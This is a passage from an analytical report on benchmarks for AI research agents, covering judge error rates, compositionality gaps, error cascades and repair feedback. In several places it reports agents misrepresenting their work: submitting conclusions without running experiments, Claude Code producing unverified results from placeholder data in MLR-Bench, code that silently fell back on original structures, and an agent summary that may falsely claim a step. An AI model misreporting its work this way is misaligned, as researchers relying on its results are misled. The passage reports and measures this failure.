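|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 70% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 82% | 8% | 4% |
| 95% | 52% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 35% |

With these error rates, the reported figure is slightly too high for agents that meet less than two thirds of their criteria, but the difference is hardly noticeable because the reported and true figures are both close to zero. For better agents, the reported figure is too low, and the gap grows as they improve. The judge would have to overlook every one of a weak agent's many unmet criteria to pass it, but a single wrong rejection is enough to fail a strong agent whose work is all correct.

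These figures are only illustrative. ShellBench chose its sample partly by the judge's verdict, so the two error rates may differ from the rates across all criteria. Its tasks, such as writing a note or editing a file, are also much easier to check than an experiment.

For AstaBench itself, the evidence is the human spot check, which found 46 of 50 marks correct (92 per cent). With so small a sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 per cent. An error rate of 8 per cent again gives 35 per cent, but here that is the chance that all the verdicts on a task are right, counting errors in either direction.

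Bragg and colleagues don't report how many of the four errors wrongly denied credit. The ones they describe gave too much credit. If all the errors did, a flawless experiment would always get full marks, and the published complete-experiment rates would be too high.

AstaBench's rule for combining evidence also makes wrong rejections more common and wrong passes rarer. The judge can wrongly find a contradiction in any of three places. If it did so 3 per cent of the time in each, independently, it would reject about 9 per cent of the criteria that the agent had met. But a mistaken pass for the report doesn't count if the judge correctly finds a contradiction in the code.

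Qiushi's result depends heavily on the direction of the judge's errors. If the judge made both kinds of mistake at the ShellBench rates, a measured step score of 82 per cent would mean the agent had met about 87 per cent of its criteria, which corresponds to a complete-experiment rate of about 17 per cent. If the judge made only generous mistakes, at the same rate of 16 per cent, the agent would have met about 79 per cent of its criteria, and the complete-experiment rate would be about 5 per cent. Both rates are consistent with the observed four complete tasks out of 40.

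A human check of a few dozen verdicts could narrow this down a lot. In Qiushi's four complete tasks, 49 criteria were marked as met, and if any of those marks is wrong, its task is incomplete. Another eight tasks each missed one criterion, so reversing any of those eight verdicts would add a complete experiment, provided the task's other marks were correct.

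## Tests that vary how much of an experiment the agent must supply

Stage scores from whole runs can't isolate the difficulty of combining stages. A better test keeps the experiment the same and varies how much of it the agent must produce. Suppose an experiment lacks two pieces of code. The agent writes each piece with the other supplied, and then writes both. An agent that passes both single tests can still fail the combined one, which can't happen when the combined score only records whether every stage passed in the same run.

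### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure for such comparisons in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked language models compound questions and also asked each part separately. The compositionality gap is the share of compound questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those where it gets every part right:

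$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{tasks with every part right but the whole wrong}}{\text{tasks with every part right}}$$

Alazraki and colleagues use the same name for the subtraction described earlier. The two versions can give very different results if an agent's performance varies from one attempt to the next. For example, an agent might write any function correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it has to write another one too, so it has no trouble combining functions. With two functions per task, it passes both single tests on 64 per cent of the tasks and also completes 64 per cent of the tasks, but not always the same ones. It fails 36 per cent of the tasks where it passed both single tests. The gap as Press and colleagues define it is therefore 36 per cent, while the subtraction gives zero.

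Repeated attempts therefore matter even more for the first version than for the subtraction, where good and bad luck cancel out on average.

Four benchmarks, AutoExperiment, SciCode, RExBench and RebuttalBench, vary what the agent must supply. None reports a compositionality gap in either sense, although AutoExperiment and SciCode have nearly enough data to calculate one.

### One to five missing functions

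Kim and colleagues built AutoExperiment, a benchmark in which the agent has to rewrite missing functions. They chose four papers that other researchers had replicated for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. They then picked 85 functions from the papers' code that average 26 lines and make an experiment crash when removed.

Each task removes between one and five functions from one paper's code. There are 85 tasks with one missing function. Removing more functions gives far too many combinations to test (977 pairs and 275,990 sets of five), so Kim and colleagues drew between 94 and 100 at random for each number of missing functions from two to five. An agent passes a task only if every result that depends on a missing function is within 5 per cent of the original. On average, it must reproduce about six results when one function is missing and almost 12 when five are.

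With a success rate of $p$ per function, the product rule predicts $p^n$ for $n$ functions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $p$ is 0.365, so it should pass $0.365^2$, or 13.3 per cent, of the tasks with two missing functions. It passed 9.6 per cent. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | One missing: observed | Two missing: expected | Two missing: observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
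| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

Kim and colleagues describe the 70 to 90 per cent drop in pass rates from one function to two as precipitous. But if success on each function were independent, these models' pass rates would still drop by 63 to 73 per cent, so most of the fall needs no further explanation. Independence also predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would pass 4.9, 1.8 and 0.6 per cent of tasks with three, four and five functions. Kim and colleagues plot these results without giving exact figures, but they write that most models' pass rates were negligible by five functions, as independence would suggest.

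All four models did somewhat worse on pairs than the power law predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nine instead of the predicted 12 or 13, and chance alone would produce a shortfall at least that large nearly one time in five. GPT-4o-mini passed two instead of seven, a shortfall with a probability of only about 3 per cent. The four results aren't independent evidence, though, since the models presumably attempted the same pairs, and an unusually hard sample would have lowered all their scores.

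### Why pairs may be harder than two single functions

Even a shortfall too large to be chance could have a cause other than trouble combining functions. When only one function is missing, the agent can see all the rest of the code, and Kim and colleagues found that it could often work out the missing function from the others. GPT-4o passed 35.3 per cent of these tasks with the paper and 34.1 per cent without it, a difference of one task. With four functions missing, agents without the paper passed no tasks. Removing a second function may therefore remove a clue to the first, which makes each function harder to write even if combining them is easy.

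The budget is another possible cause. An agent gets 50 steps, 30 minutes and $1 of model use per task, however many functions it has to write. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs cost $0.90 on average. If no run exceeded $1, at least 80 per cent must have cost more than $0.50, so many were probably close to the limit. An agent that can write five functions but runs out of budget would get the same result as one that can't handle that many.

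Small errors can also add up. A function that shifts a result by 4 per cent passes when tested alone, but two such functions together may push the result outside the 5 per cent margin.

The mix of papers also changes with the number of missing functions. One of the four papers, on using explanations to guide image classifiers, supplied 33 of the 85 functions, or 39 per cent. Because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of functions, the same paper accounts for 86 per cent of the possible sets of five. If Kim and colleagues gave every set the same chance of selection, their tasks with five missing functions mostly test this one codebase. Each task holds its experiment fixed, but the averages for one and five missing functions come from quite different sets of experiments.

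Most of these problems would disappear if Kim and colleagues compared each pair with its own two functions. Every function in the 94 pairs also has its own test, so they could count the pairs in which the agent passed both single tests but failed the pair. The loss of context and the fixed budget would still affect that count. To address the budget, Kim and colleagues could double it for pairs.

### Repeated attempts and interactive scaffolds

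Such a count would also need repeated attempts, and AutoExperiment reports some for single functions. GPT-4o passed 35.3 per cent of the tasks in one attempt and 48.2 per cent in at least one of five. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 31.8 and 42.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues take the gap as a sign that a better way of choosing among attempts would help. When the model itself chose the best of its five answers, the pass rate improved somewhat but stayed well below what a perfect choice would give.

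These increases are much smaller than they would be if all the functions were equally hard. GPT-4o failed about half of the functions on all five attempts, whereas with equal difficulty it would have succeeded at least once on 89 per cent of the tasks. Its success therefore depends mostly on which function is missing.

Even when GPT-4o can write a function, chance affects whether it does so in a given run. Dividing 35.3 by 48.2 suggests that it got such functions right in about 73 per cent of attempts. If that rate were the same for all of them, it would write two correctly in the same run only 54 per cent of the time, even if it had no trouble combining them. Chance alone could therefore produce a compositionality gap of up to 46 per cent when the gap is calculated from one run of each test.

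The choice of scaffold affected GPT-4o much more than o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In the interactive scaffold, the agent decides when to read, edit or run something. In the fixed one, the software finds relevant passages in the paper and the code, the model writes the function once, and the software runs it. GPT-4o passed 35.3 per cent of the tasks in the interactive scaffold and 8.3 per cent in the fixed one. For o3-mini, the figures were 33.3 and 27.8 per cent, consistent with 12 and 10 passes out of 36 tasks.

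Part of the advantage comes from debugging, because more than two thirds of the agents' first attempts crashed. Letting o3-mini think for longer in the fixed scaffold also helped up to a point, raising its pass rate from 8.3 per cent with no reasoning to at most 27.8 per cent. Kim and colleagues made these comparisons only with one function missing. If interaction helps agents to fit pieces of code together, its advantage should grow with the number of missing functions, but nobody has published that test for AutoExperiment. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the pass rates don't show how well current agents would do.

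### Supplying the earlier steps in SciCode

AutoExperiment removes parts of finished code, whereas *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) has models build a solution one step at a time. Scientists wrote the programming problems based on their own research in fields such as optics, quantum chemistry and ecology, and divided each problem into steps. For each step, the model writes one Python function, which must pass numerical tests and tests based on the science, such as whether a simulated magnet changes phase at the right temperature.

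Most steps build on earlier ones. The benchmark can give the model either the scientists' correct solutions to those earlier steps or the model's own solutions, which may be wrong. The standard setting uses the model's own. A whole problem counts as solved only if every step is correct and the combined program also gives the right result.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.0 per cent on steps and 4.6 per cent on whole problems, both in the standard setting. A whole problem counts as solved only if every step passes in the same run and the combined program passes one extra test. These scores don't show how many problems the model failed despite being able to do every step, because a mistake in an early step may have made later ones fail.

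The other setting could show this if an evaluator tested every step with correct earlier solutions, found the problems where the model passes all the steps, and counted how many of these problems it fails when it has to use its own code. Tian and colleagues don't include this count in their main results. For three models, they plot the success rate on a step against the number of correct earlier solutions supplied. The rate generally rises up to nine solutions, except at seven, and then starts to fall. They suggest that correct solutions work as examples, and that very long inputs become hard for the model to handle. But the steps with nine predecessors are different from those with two, and occur only in long problems, so the rate may change because the steps themselves are easier or harder.

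Tian and colleagues also vary how much scientific knowledge the model has to supply. In one setting, it gets the scientists' explanation of the relevant theory. This helped both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's step score rose from 25.0 to 35.4 per cent, and it solved six whole problems instead of one. It still had to write all the steps and join them, so in at least five problems the obstacle seems to have been a lack of knowledge rather than joining the steps. Zhang and colleagues point out that neither setting tests whether a model could have divided up the problem itself, because the scientists have already done that.

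### Recent SciCode scores

Newer scores on both measures are hard to find. The official SciCode leaderboard had both as of January 2025, when OpenAI's o1-preview was in first place with 28.5 per cent of steps and 7.7 per cent of whole problems. Later leaderboards tend to give a single figure, and it isn't always clear what it counts:

| Leaderboard | Best score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
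| Princeton's HAL, models up to October 2025 | 9.2% | Apparently whole problems |
| LLM Stats, May 2026 | 59.0% | Not stated |
| Mercor, August 2026 | 15.0% | Unclear |

*SciCode* has 65 whole problems, and every single-run score on its HAL page is a multiple of 1/65. The best agents there, which used o3 and o4-mini, solved six problems. HAL has since stopped adding new models. LLM Stats' *SciCode* page lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 59.0 per cent, which is probably a step score. Epoch AI also publishes step scores, measured by the company Artificial Analysis. Mercor's *SciCode* page mentions both 65 tasks and 288 steps.

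A model that scores 59 per cent on steps could easily be no better than one that scores 15 per cent on whole problems. Problems average 4.4 steps, so a model that gets each step right 59 per cent of the time would solve about 10 per cent of whole problems if the steps were independent. Berkeley Lab's *About SciCode* explains that some evaluators supply the scientific background, which makes their scores higher than standard ones. If the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is a step score, step scores have risen a lot since 2024. But without a whole-problem score for the same model, it is impossible to tell whether the gap between step and whole-problem scores has changed.

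### Hints in RExBench

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee et al., 2025) keeps the whole task and varies how much guidance the agent gets. Each of its 12 tasks extends a published paper with a new experiment that builds on the paper's code. One paper, for example, tested whether language models can learn an invented word from its definition. The extension replaces the invented words with real English ones to test whether models struggle to ignore a meaning they already know. An expert wrote a private solution for each task, and the agent's code must reproduce the expert's numbers.

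The agent always gets the paper, the code and a description of the extension. At the first level of hints, it also learns where to find things, such as which function to edit or where the documentation explains a setting. The second level adds step-by-step instructions for writing the code. The agent couldn't run Python in any of these conditions, so it had to submit untested code.

Edwards and colleagues report three scores. File recall is the share of the files the expert changed that the agent also changed. Execution success is the share of runs in which the code finished without errors, and final success is the share in which its results matched the expert's. The table gives the percentage scores of the three best agents, all in OpenHands. Each score is an average over 60 runs, five per task.

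| Model | Hints | File recall | Execution | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | None | 72 | 70 | 42 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Where to look | 80 | 80 | 62 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Step by step | 84 | 82 | 50 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None | 76 | 68 | 33 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Where to look | 83 | 68 | 43 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Step by step | 89 | 78 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | None | 76 | 62 | 27 |
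| GPT-5 | Where to look | 85 | 63 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | Step by step | 84 | 70 | 43 |

A run can fail one of these three scores and still pass a later one. For example, an agent can put its code in new files and still get the right result. On a task about instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions), Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in two of five runs without changing any of the files that the expert had changed. On the same task, the benchmark recorded three successful runs by Claude 4.5 Opus as failed executions.

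A lot of code ran but gave wrong results. Without hints, Claude 4 Sonnet's code finished in 41 of 60 runs but was correct in only 20. In one task, both Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 misused a tool for handling sentence structure. Their code caught the resulting error and fell back on the sentence structure from the original paper, so the script finished normally.

Hints about where to look raised final success by 10 to 20 percentage points for all three models, so part of the difficulty was finding information that the agents already had. Step-by-step instructions had a less consistent effect. They helped GPT-5 further, made no difference to Claude 4 Sonnet's average, and reduced Claude 4.5 Opus's successful runs from 37 to 30.

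One task accounts for much of that fall. In an extension on tracking objects through a story, Claude 4.5 Opus failed all five runs without hints, passed all five when it knew where to look, and failed all five again with step-by-step instructions. With only 12 tasks, such a swing moves the average by eight percentage points. Edwards and colleagues examined a similar case, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet always succeeded until it got the detailed instructions. The instructions called for an existing helper function, which it used wrongly. Without them, it had written its own version, which worked. So supplying more of the solution can make a task harder, because an agent may be able to solve a problem its own way but not the expert's way.

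The step-by-step hints give the agent most of the plan, but it still has to write all the code and make it work together. The best agents still failed at least half of their runs with these hints, so planning can't be the only obstacle. They may also have trouble writing the individual pieces or combining them. Edwards and colleagues never test the pieces separately, so they can't calculate a compositionality gap. They did find that agents succeeded less often on tasks where the expert had changed more lines of code. This resembles the decline in AutoExperiment, but here the longer solutions belong to different tasks, which may also be harder for other reasons.

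The hints were also meant to check that the tasks are possible, but for two of the 12, no agent succeeded at any level of help. On one of these, Claude 4.5 Opus wrote code that executed in all ten runs with hints, but its results never matched. Strict grading is unlikely to be the reason. Where results vary by chance, the benchmark accepts any within two standard deviations of the average of five runs of the expert's code. If the variation is normally distributed, a correct program would land outside that range about 14 per cent of the time for a single number, far too rarely to explain ten failures in a row. Edwards and colleagues say they found no correct solution that the grading had rejected. The agents may have lacked some necessary skill, or the task description may have left out something that the expert took for granted.

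### A finished plan or only a claim

*RebuttalBench* (2026) varies the help at an earlier point, when the agent would plan the experiment. It uses 127 experiments that researchers ran to answer reviewers' requests for more evidence on 74 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026. In one variant, the agent gets a detailed plan and only has to write and run the code. In the other, it gets a scientific claim and has to plan the experiment as well. In both, a second agent judges whether the results support the findings from the original reply.

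The comparison would show how much worse agents do when they have to plan for themselves, but the benchmark's dataset page has no scores, and its makers say there that they haven't yet fully run the variant without a plan. They have used agent runs to confirm that 46 of the 127 experiments work. For the other 81, they have checked only that the necessary models and datasets are available.

Future scores will need careful interpretation because the variants differ in more than whether they supply a plan. An agent that gets only the claim knows what the experiment is supposed to support, whereas the version with a plan keeps the claims in separate files for the judge. Knowing the expected answer could offset some of the difficulty of planning, especially if the agent stops as soon as its results look right. If agents do worse without a supplied plan, their plans may be bad, or they may plan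 well but fail to carry the plans out. To tell these apart, the makers could have experts grade the plans separately from the results, and check how often an agent fails with a good plan of its own after succeeding with the supplied one.

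## How errors pass between stages and how agents repair them

A bad plan can ruin the code and results that depend on it. But running the code can reveal the mistake, and the agent can go back and fix it. Both processes make the stages depend on one another, and they affect stage scores and complete-experiment rates differently.

### A model with two stages

Suppose an agent writes some code and then draws a conclusion from its output. The code is correct at first with probability $p$. If it is wrong, the agent notices and repairs it with probability $r$. With correct code, the agent reaches the right conclusion with probability $q$. If the code stays wrong, the agent may still get the conclusion right, for instance by guessing, with probability $g$. The grader sees only the final version, so the scores are:

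$$\text{code score}=p+(1-p)\,r$$

$$\text{complete rate}=q\,\bigl(p+(1-p)\,r\bigr)$$

$$\text{conclusion score}=\text{complete rate}+g\,(1-p)(1-r)$$

With $p=0.6$ and $q=0.7$, this gives:

| Errors repaired ($r$) | Right conclusion despite wrong code ($g$) | Code score | Conclusion score | Product of the two scores | Complete rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 42% | 42% |
| 0% | 0% | 60% | 42% | 25% | 42% |
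| 50% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 56% | 56% |
| 50% | 0% | 80% | 56% | 45% | 56% |

Wrong code never affects the conclusion in the first row but always makes it wrong in the second, which lowers the conclusion score from 70 to 42 per cent. The complete rate stays the same, because a run with wrong code was already incomplete. Errors that carry forward therefore lower the later stage scores, but they can't by themselves explain a low complete-experiment rate. They also concentrate failures in the same runs, which puts the complete rate above the product of the stage scores. This may be one reason several agents on EXP-Bench had complete rates at or above that product.

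Repair raises the complete rate, and the effect grows with the number of requirements. An agent that meets each of 12.7 independent criteria 70 per cent of the time completes about 1 per cent of its experiments. If it repaired half of its failures, it would meet each criterion 85 per cent of the time and complete about 13 per cent.

The value of $r$ depends on the kind of error. An agent can hardly overlook a crash. But if its code flips the test photographs along with the training ones, the program runs normally and prints a believable accuracy, so the agent has little reason to look for a mistake.

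### Failures by phase on EXP-Bench

Kon and colleagues collected 3,238 observations about what went wrong in their agents' runs and grouped them into 361 types. These were among the most common:

| Phase | Failure | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Incomplete or misclassified variables | 16.1% |
| Design | Irrelevant additions | 7.6% |
| Implementation | Missing essential components | 39.7% |
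| Execution | Environment or dependency errors | 29.4% |
| Execution | Script and file errors | 23.8% |
| Execution | Missing set-up script | 7.0% |
| Conclusion | Missing conclusion | 26.2% |
| Conclusion | Wrong interpretation | 19.7% |

Kon and colleagues don't say what these percentages are shares of. The rows above add up to about 169 per cent, so they can't be a breakdown of a single total. They are probably shares of the failures within each phase, though they could be shares of runs, since one run can fail in several ways. Kon and colleagues use the 39.7 per cent figure to argue that the most common problems arose in implementation. If the percentages are shares within each phase, that figure shows only that missing components were the main type of implementation failure.

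The categories also don't connect a failure to its cause. If an agent leaves out the function that loads a trained model, the script may crash and produce no results, leaving the agent nothing to conclude. That one mistake would appear as a failure in three phases. Some of the missing conclusions probably result from earlier mistakes like this, but the published counts can't show how many.

The agent may have had no chance to repair some execution errors, because they appeared only when the validator reran the code after the agent had finished.

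### One missing model or dataset

Qiushi Engine's results on AstaBench include clearer cases of one problem causing several misses. The agent lacked GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 for the task of extracting patients' medication details from clinical text, and it missed six of 13 criteria. Two were for using the models, and the others were for comparing model sizes, repeating the runs, testing for statistical significance and combining the results in a meta-analysis. In another task, the agent couldn't get a dataset and missed the criteria for the dataset, significance testing and cross-validation, which checks a result on different portions of the data.

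Li and colleagues describe both cases as cascades. The agent couldn't compare model sizes without the models, so the description is convincing there. It is less convincing for the repeated runs, because the agent could have done them with a substitute model, and Qiushi also skipped repeated runs in many tasks where it had everything it needed.

If the missing models and dataset had been available, and the agent had then met all nine criteria, Qiushi's average score would have risen from 81.6 to 83.2 per cent and its number of complete experiments from four to six. Fixing the source of a cascade can therefore matter much more for the complete-experiment rate than for the average score, provided nothing else is wrong with the run.

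### Where errors begin

In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to trace each error to the stage where it began. The agents they tested get a research question from a published study and have to rediscover its main finding with their own experiment. One question is how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. According to the original study, accuracy is highest when the information is near the beginning or the end.

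A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into individual claims and compares them. The main score, F1, combines the share of the agent's claims that were correct with the share of the published claims that the agent found. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored highest of four agents, with 46.7 out of 100, using the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.

For each wrong or missing claim, a language model searched the agent's log for the cause, and Wang and colleagues reviewed its answer. They found that planning and conclusions accounted for most errors in all four agents. In a task on racial bias in medical predictions, for example, the original researchers removed all signs of race from patients' records and then added back a single label, so that nothing else differed. Wang and colleagues report that every agent skipped the removal. Two agents scored zero and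 none averaged more than 34.2. Running the code won't reveal this error, because the program works without the removal step.

However, an appendix includes one agent's summary of the same task, in which the agent says it removed all racial cues and found no significant differences. Either this report was false, or the agent made roughly the right comparison and got a different answer, which the benchmark would count as an error.

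The sorting method also favours planning and conclusion errors. When a claim is missing, the language model is told to check for a planning error before it considers a faulty analysis, and any departure from the original method counts as a planning error. The four labels for a wrong claim (contradictory, unrelated, overgeneralised and alternative) describe how the claim differs from the published finding, not what caused the error. A wrong claim caused by faulty code would presumably still count as a conclusion error.

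Wang and colleagues classed only about 5 to 11 per cent of the agents' wrong claims as plausible alternatives. Their evidence that coding was a minor problem is weaker than it looks.

The main source of errors also depends on the tasks. FIRE-Bench's 30 core tasks need little computing power and leave the design to the agent, and the most common failures were in planning. On five more demanding neural-network tasks, OpenHands with GPT-5 took more than an hour on three, and the most common failures shifted to implementation and execution. EXP-Bench also has demanding experiments, and its detailed instructions supply much of the design, so it's not surprising that many agents failed at writing and running the code.

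### A benchmark that interrupts the chain

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) prevents a failed data search from spoiling the later stages. The benchmark has 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human researchers have already tested on new data. The agent first extracts information about the study and, for 19 of the claims, searches the web for suitable new data. It then plans and runs the analysis, and finally decides whether the claim holds up. Whatever the search finds, the agent gets the data that the human researchers used.

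An LLM judge scores the design, execution and interpretation out of 100. The last column shows how often the agent's final verdict agreed with the human researchers'.

| Model | Found all required data | Design | Execution | Interpretation | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 of 19 | 79 | 95 | 91 | 30 of 39 |
| o3 | 3 of 19 | 84 | 95 | 95 | 26 of 39 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 19 | 77 | 80 | 82 | 24 of 39 |
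| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 19 | 69 | 69 | 87 | 19 of 39 |

If the agents had not been given the data, their weak search would probably have stopped most of these replications before any analysis, and the execution scores would have been much lower. The high scores show what the agents could do with the right data, but not how many claims they could have replicated from start to finish.

The verdicts were also much worse than the scores for the stages just before them. An agent that always decided the claim held up would be right 20 times out of 39, one more than GPT-5-mini. The execution score comes from ten yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent got the code to run and documented the output. The judge has no reference results for these checks, so an agent can pass all ten with an analysis that gives the wrong numbers.

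Nguyen and colleagues found that when agents translated the original analysis code into Python, they sometimes introduced errors they couldn't see. Much of the original code was in other languages, such as R, and often failed because of missing software. Translation made the code more likely to run, but the translated version sometimes produced different numbers, which led to wrong verdicts.

### Results without an experiment

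Errors don't always carry forward to later stages, because an agent can submit a plausible design and conclusion without running the experiment. OpenHands agents often did this on EXP-Bench. FIRE-Bench's error categories include "premature termination", for agents that write the scripts but stop before running them.

Zhang and colleagues describe a similar result from MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of open-ended machine learning research. Claude Code produced unverified results based on synthetic or placeholder data in eight of the ten tasks it attempted. The judge could inspect the execution records as well as the finished paper. Someone who read only the paper might have thought the experiments had taken place.

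In the two-stage model, these runs have a high $g$, which raises the conclusion score but adds nothing to the complete rate. They can also make the complete rate lower than the product of the stage scores. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. In 50, it skips the experiment and guesses the conclusion, correctly in 20 cases. In the other 50, it works on the code until time runs out and never submits a conclusion, but the code runs in 30 cases. The conclusion score is therefore 20 per cent and the execution score is 30 per cent. If the stages were independent, six runs would pass both, but none does.

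In EXP-Bench, when both scaffolds used Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenHands reached more correct conclusions than IterativeAgent, but its code ran less often.

### Repair steps in Qiushi's runs

Qiushi Engine labels each step with a state, such as planning, verifying or repairing. Li and colleagues counted 184 repair steps in the 40 runs on AstaBench's Hard tasks. The run with the most repair steps (25 of 79) met all 16 of its criteria. Its task was to combine two methods for making summaries more faithful to their sources and test the combination on two datasets. In that run, the agent fixed failed training runs, mismatched data formats and wrong settings.

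The run with the second-highest number of repairs went much worse. It spent 22 of its 75 steps on problems such as conflicting software libraries, failed imports and data in the wrong format, and met 10 of 15 criteria. The agent got the main system working but never measured the accuracy of the system's answers, repeated the runs or did the ablation study. It tried to finish many times but kept finding more problems. Repair can evidently use up the steps that an agent needs for the rest of the experiment.

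Over all 40 runs, the share of steps spent on repair had a weak positive correlation with the score (0.24). With so few runs, the 95 per cent interval is about −0.08 to 0.51, so there may be no relationship. The number of repairs was almost uncorrelated with the number of missed criteria (−0.06).

These figures can't show how much repair helped. A difficult task produces more errors to repair and is harder to complete, which could hide a large benefit. But an agent that stops early makes few repairs and misses many criteria, which could make repair look more useful than it is. One run ended after only 13 steps with six of its 12 criteria unmet, including the basic measurements of accuracy. Li and colleagues also warn against reading the correlations as cause and effect.

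A proper test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without the chance to rerun its code. The comparison of an interactive and a fixed scaffold on AutoExperiment comes closer, but those scaffolds also differ in other ways.

### What feedback adds

*RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) varies how much information an agent gets about its mistakes. In each of its 102 tasks, the agent writes missing functions or classes based on the method described in a research paper. Unit tests check each attempt by comparing the new code's output with the original's. The agent gets up to ten rounds. After each failed attempt, another language model, acting as a researcher, gives feedback at one of five levels, each of which adds to the one before.

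| Level | What the agent learns after a failed attempt | Tasks GPT-5 solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | That the code failed, with the execution log | 29.4% |
| 1 | A short description of the error | 45.1% |
| 2 | Why the error occurred | 55.9% |
| 3 | How to fix it, in words | 63.7% |
| 4 | The correct code | 71.6% |

GPT-5 could apparently repair many errors once it understood them, but it often couldn't work out the cause from the log. Explaining what went wrong and why, without directly telling the agent how to fix it, accounts for 26.5 of the 42.2 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels. The agent knows that its code is wrong even at level 0, so detection isn't the problem.

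Working over several rounds also made a big difference at level 0. Miao and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank of 6.0 per cent for GPT-5, which implies that at least 27 of the 30 tasks it solved at this level were solved after a failed attempt. The score gives a task 1 point if the agent solves it in the first round, 1/2 in the second and so on down to 1/10 in the tenth, and averages the points over all tasks. If GPT-5 had solved four or more tasks in the first round, its score would have been higher than 6.0 per cent even if the other solved tasks had all taken ten rounds.

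Some of those early failures may have occurred because the agent hadn't finished its code. It gets only three actions per round before its code goes to the tests automatically, and reading a file uses one of them. In later rounds, the agent has had more time as well as more information.

The rise to 71.6 per cent relies on feedback from a model that can see the original code and, at level 4, passes on the solution, so it doesn't measure how well an agent can correct itself. In a real experiment, usually nobody has a correct version to compare with. Even the unit tests at level 0 reveal errors that an agent working alone might never notice.

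GPT-5 still failed 29 of the 102 tasks at level 4, which Miao and colleagues designed to test whether a model can fit correct code into an existing project. Fitting the code in seems to be hard sometimes, although the agent may also have run out of rounds if each piece of feedback dealt with only one of several errors.

### Whether earlier mistakes cause new ones

So far, the two-stage model treats a repaired mistake as if it had never happened. That assumption may not hold, because Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that language models make more errors when their earlier errors are still in the text they are working from.

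The task is to keep a running total. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one of these words, looks up its number and adds it to the total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the smaller ones, Qwen3-32B, got all 15 turns right less than half the time.

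Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no less affected by the errors in them.

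Qwen3 models that reason before each answer were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues found that these models didn't refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning, which may be why the errors had no effect. Telling models to check their previous work was much less effective. It helped some models at first, but they ran out of context sooner, and the reasoning models sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Removing older turns from the history also helped, but that only works if the model no longer needs them.

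Under strict grading, an unrepaired error already makes the run incomplete, so any further errors it causes don't change the complete-experiment rate. Those further errors do matter when the agent has fixed the original error but its failed attempts are still in the log. In the two-stage example with half of the errors repaired, the complete rate was 56 per cent. If the agent reached the right conclusion only 40 per cent of the time after a repair, instead of 70 per cent, the rate would be 50 per cent, so repair would still raise the rate, but by less.

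Nobody has measured this loss in research agents. Sinha and colleagues left the wrong answers in the history uncorrected. A log that contains an error and its successful fix might have a different effect, and might even help the agent avoid the same mistake. A research agent can't ignore its earlier work as the Qwen3 models did, because its conclusion depends on the code and results it has already produced.

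For more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues have only rough estimates. They read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on their own mistakes. They found this pattern in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33 per cent on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures probably overstate how often earlier errors caused later ones, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when it doesn't know what else to try.

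## Agents on whole research projects in 2026

Benchmarks like EXP-Bench and AstaBench describe the experiment in advance, so the agent doesn't have to choose what to test, judge whether the results answer the question, or decide when to start again. These are some of the hardest decisions in research, and in 2026 researchers gave later models tasks that include them, some with much longer budgets. The agents again did many parts of the task well but rarely succeeded at all of it. None of these studies used the same grading stages as EXP-Bench, so they don't update its 2025 figure of 0.5 per cent for complete experiments.

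### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. An agent tried to answer each question and write a paper, which members of the original research teams then reviewed as if for the conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same problem.

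One question was whether researchers can split a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about table rows from labelled examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when TabPFN's accuracy on new data has fallen, without access to that data's correct labels.

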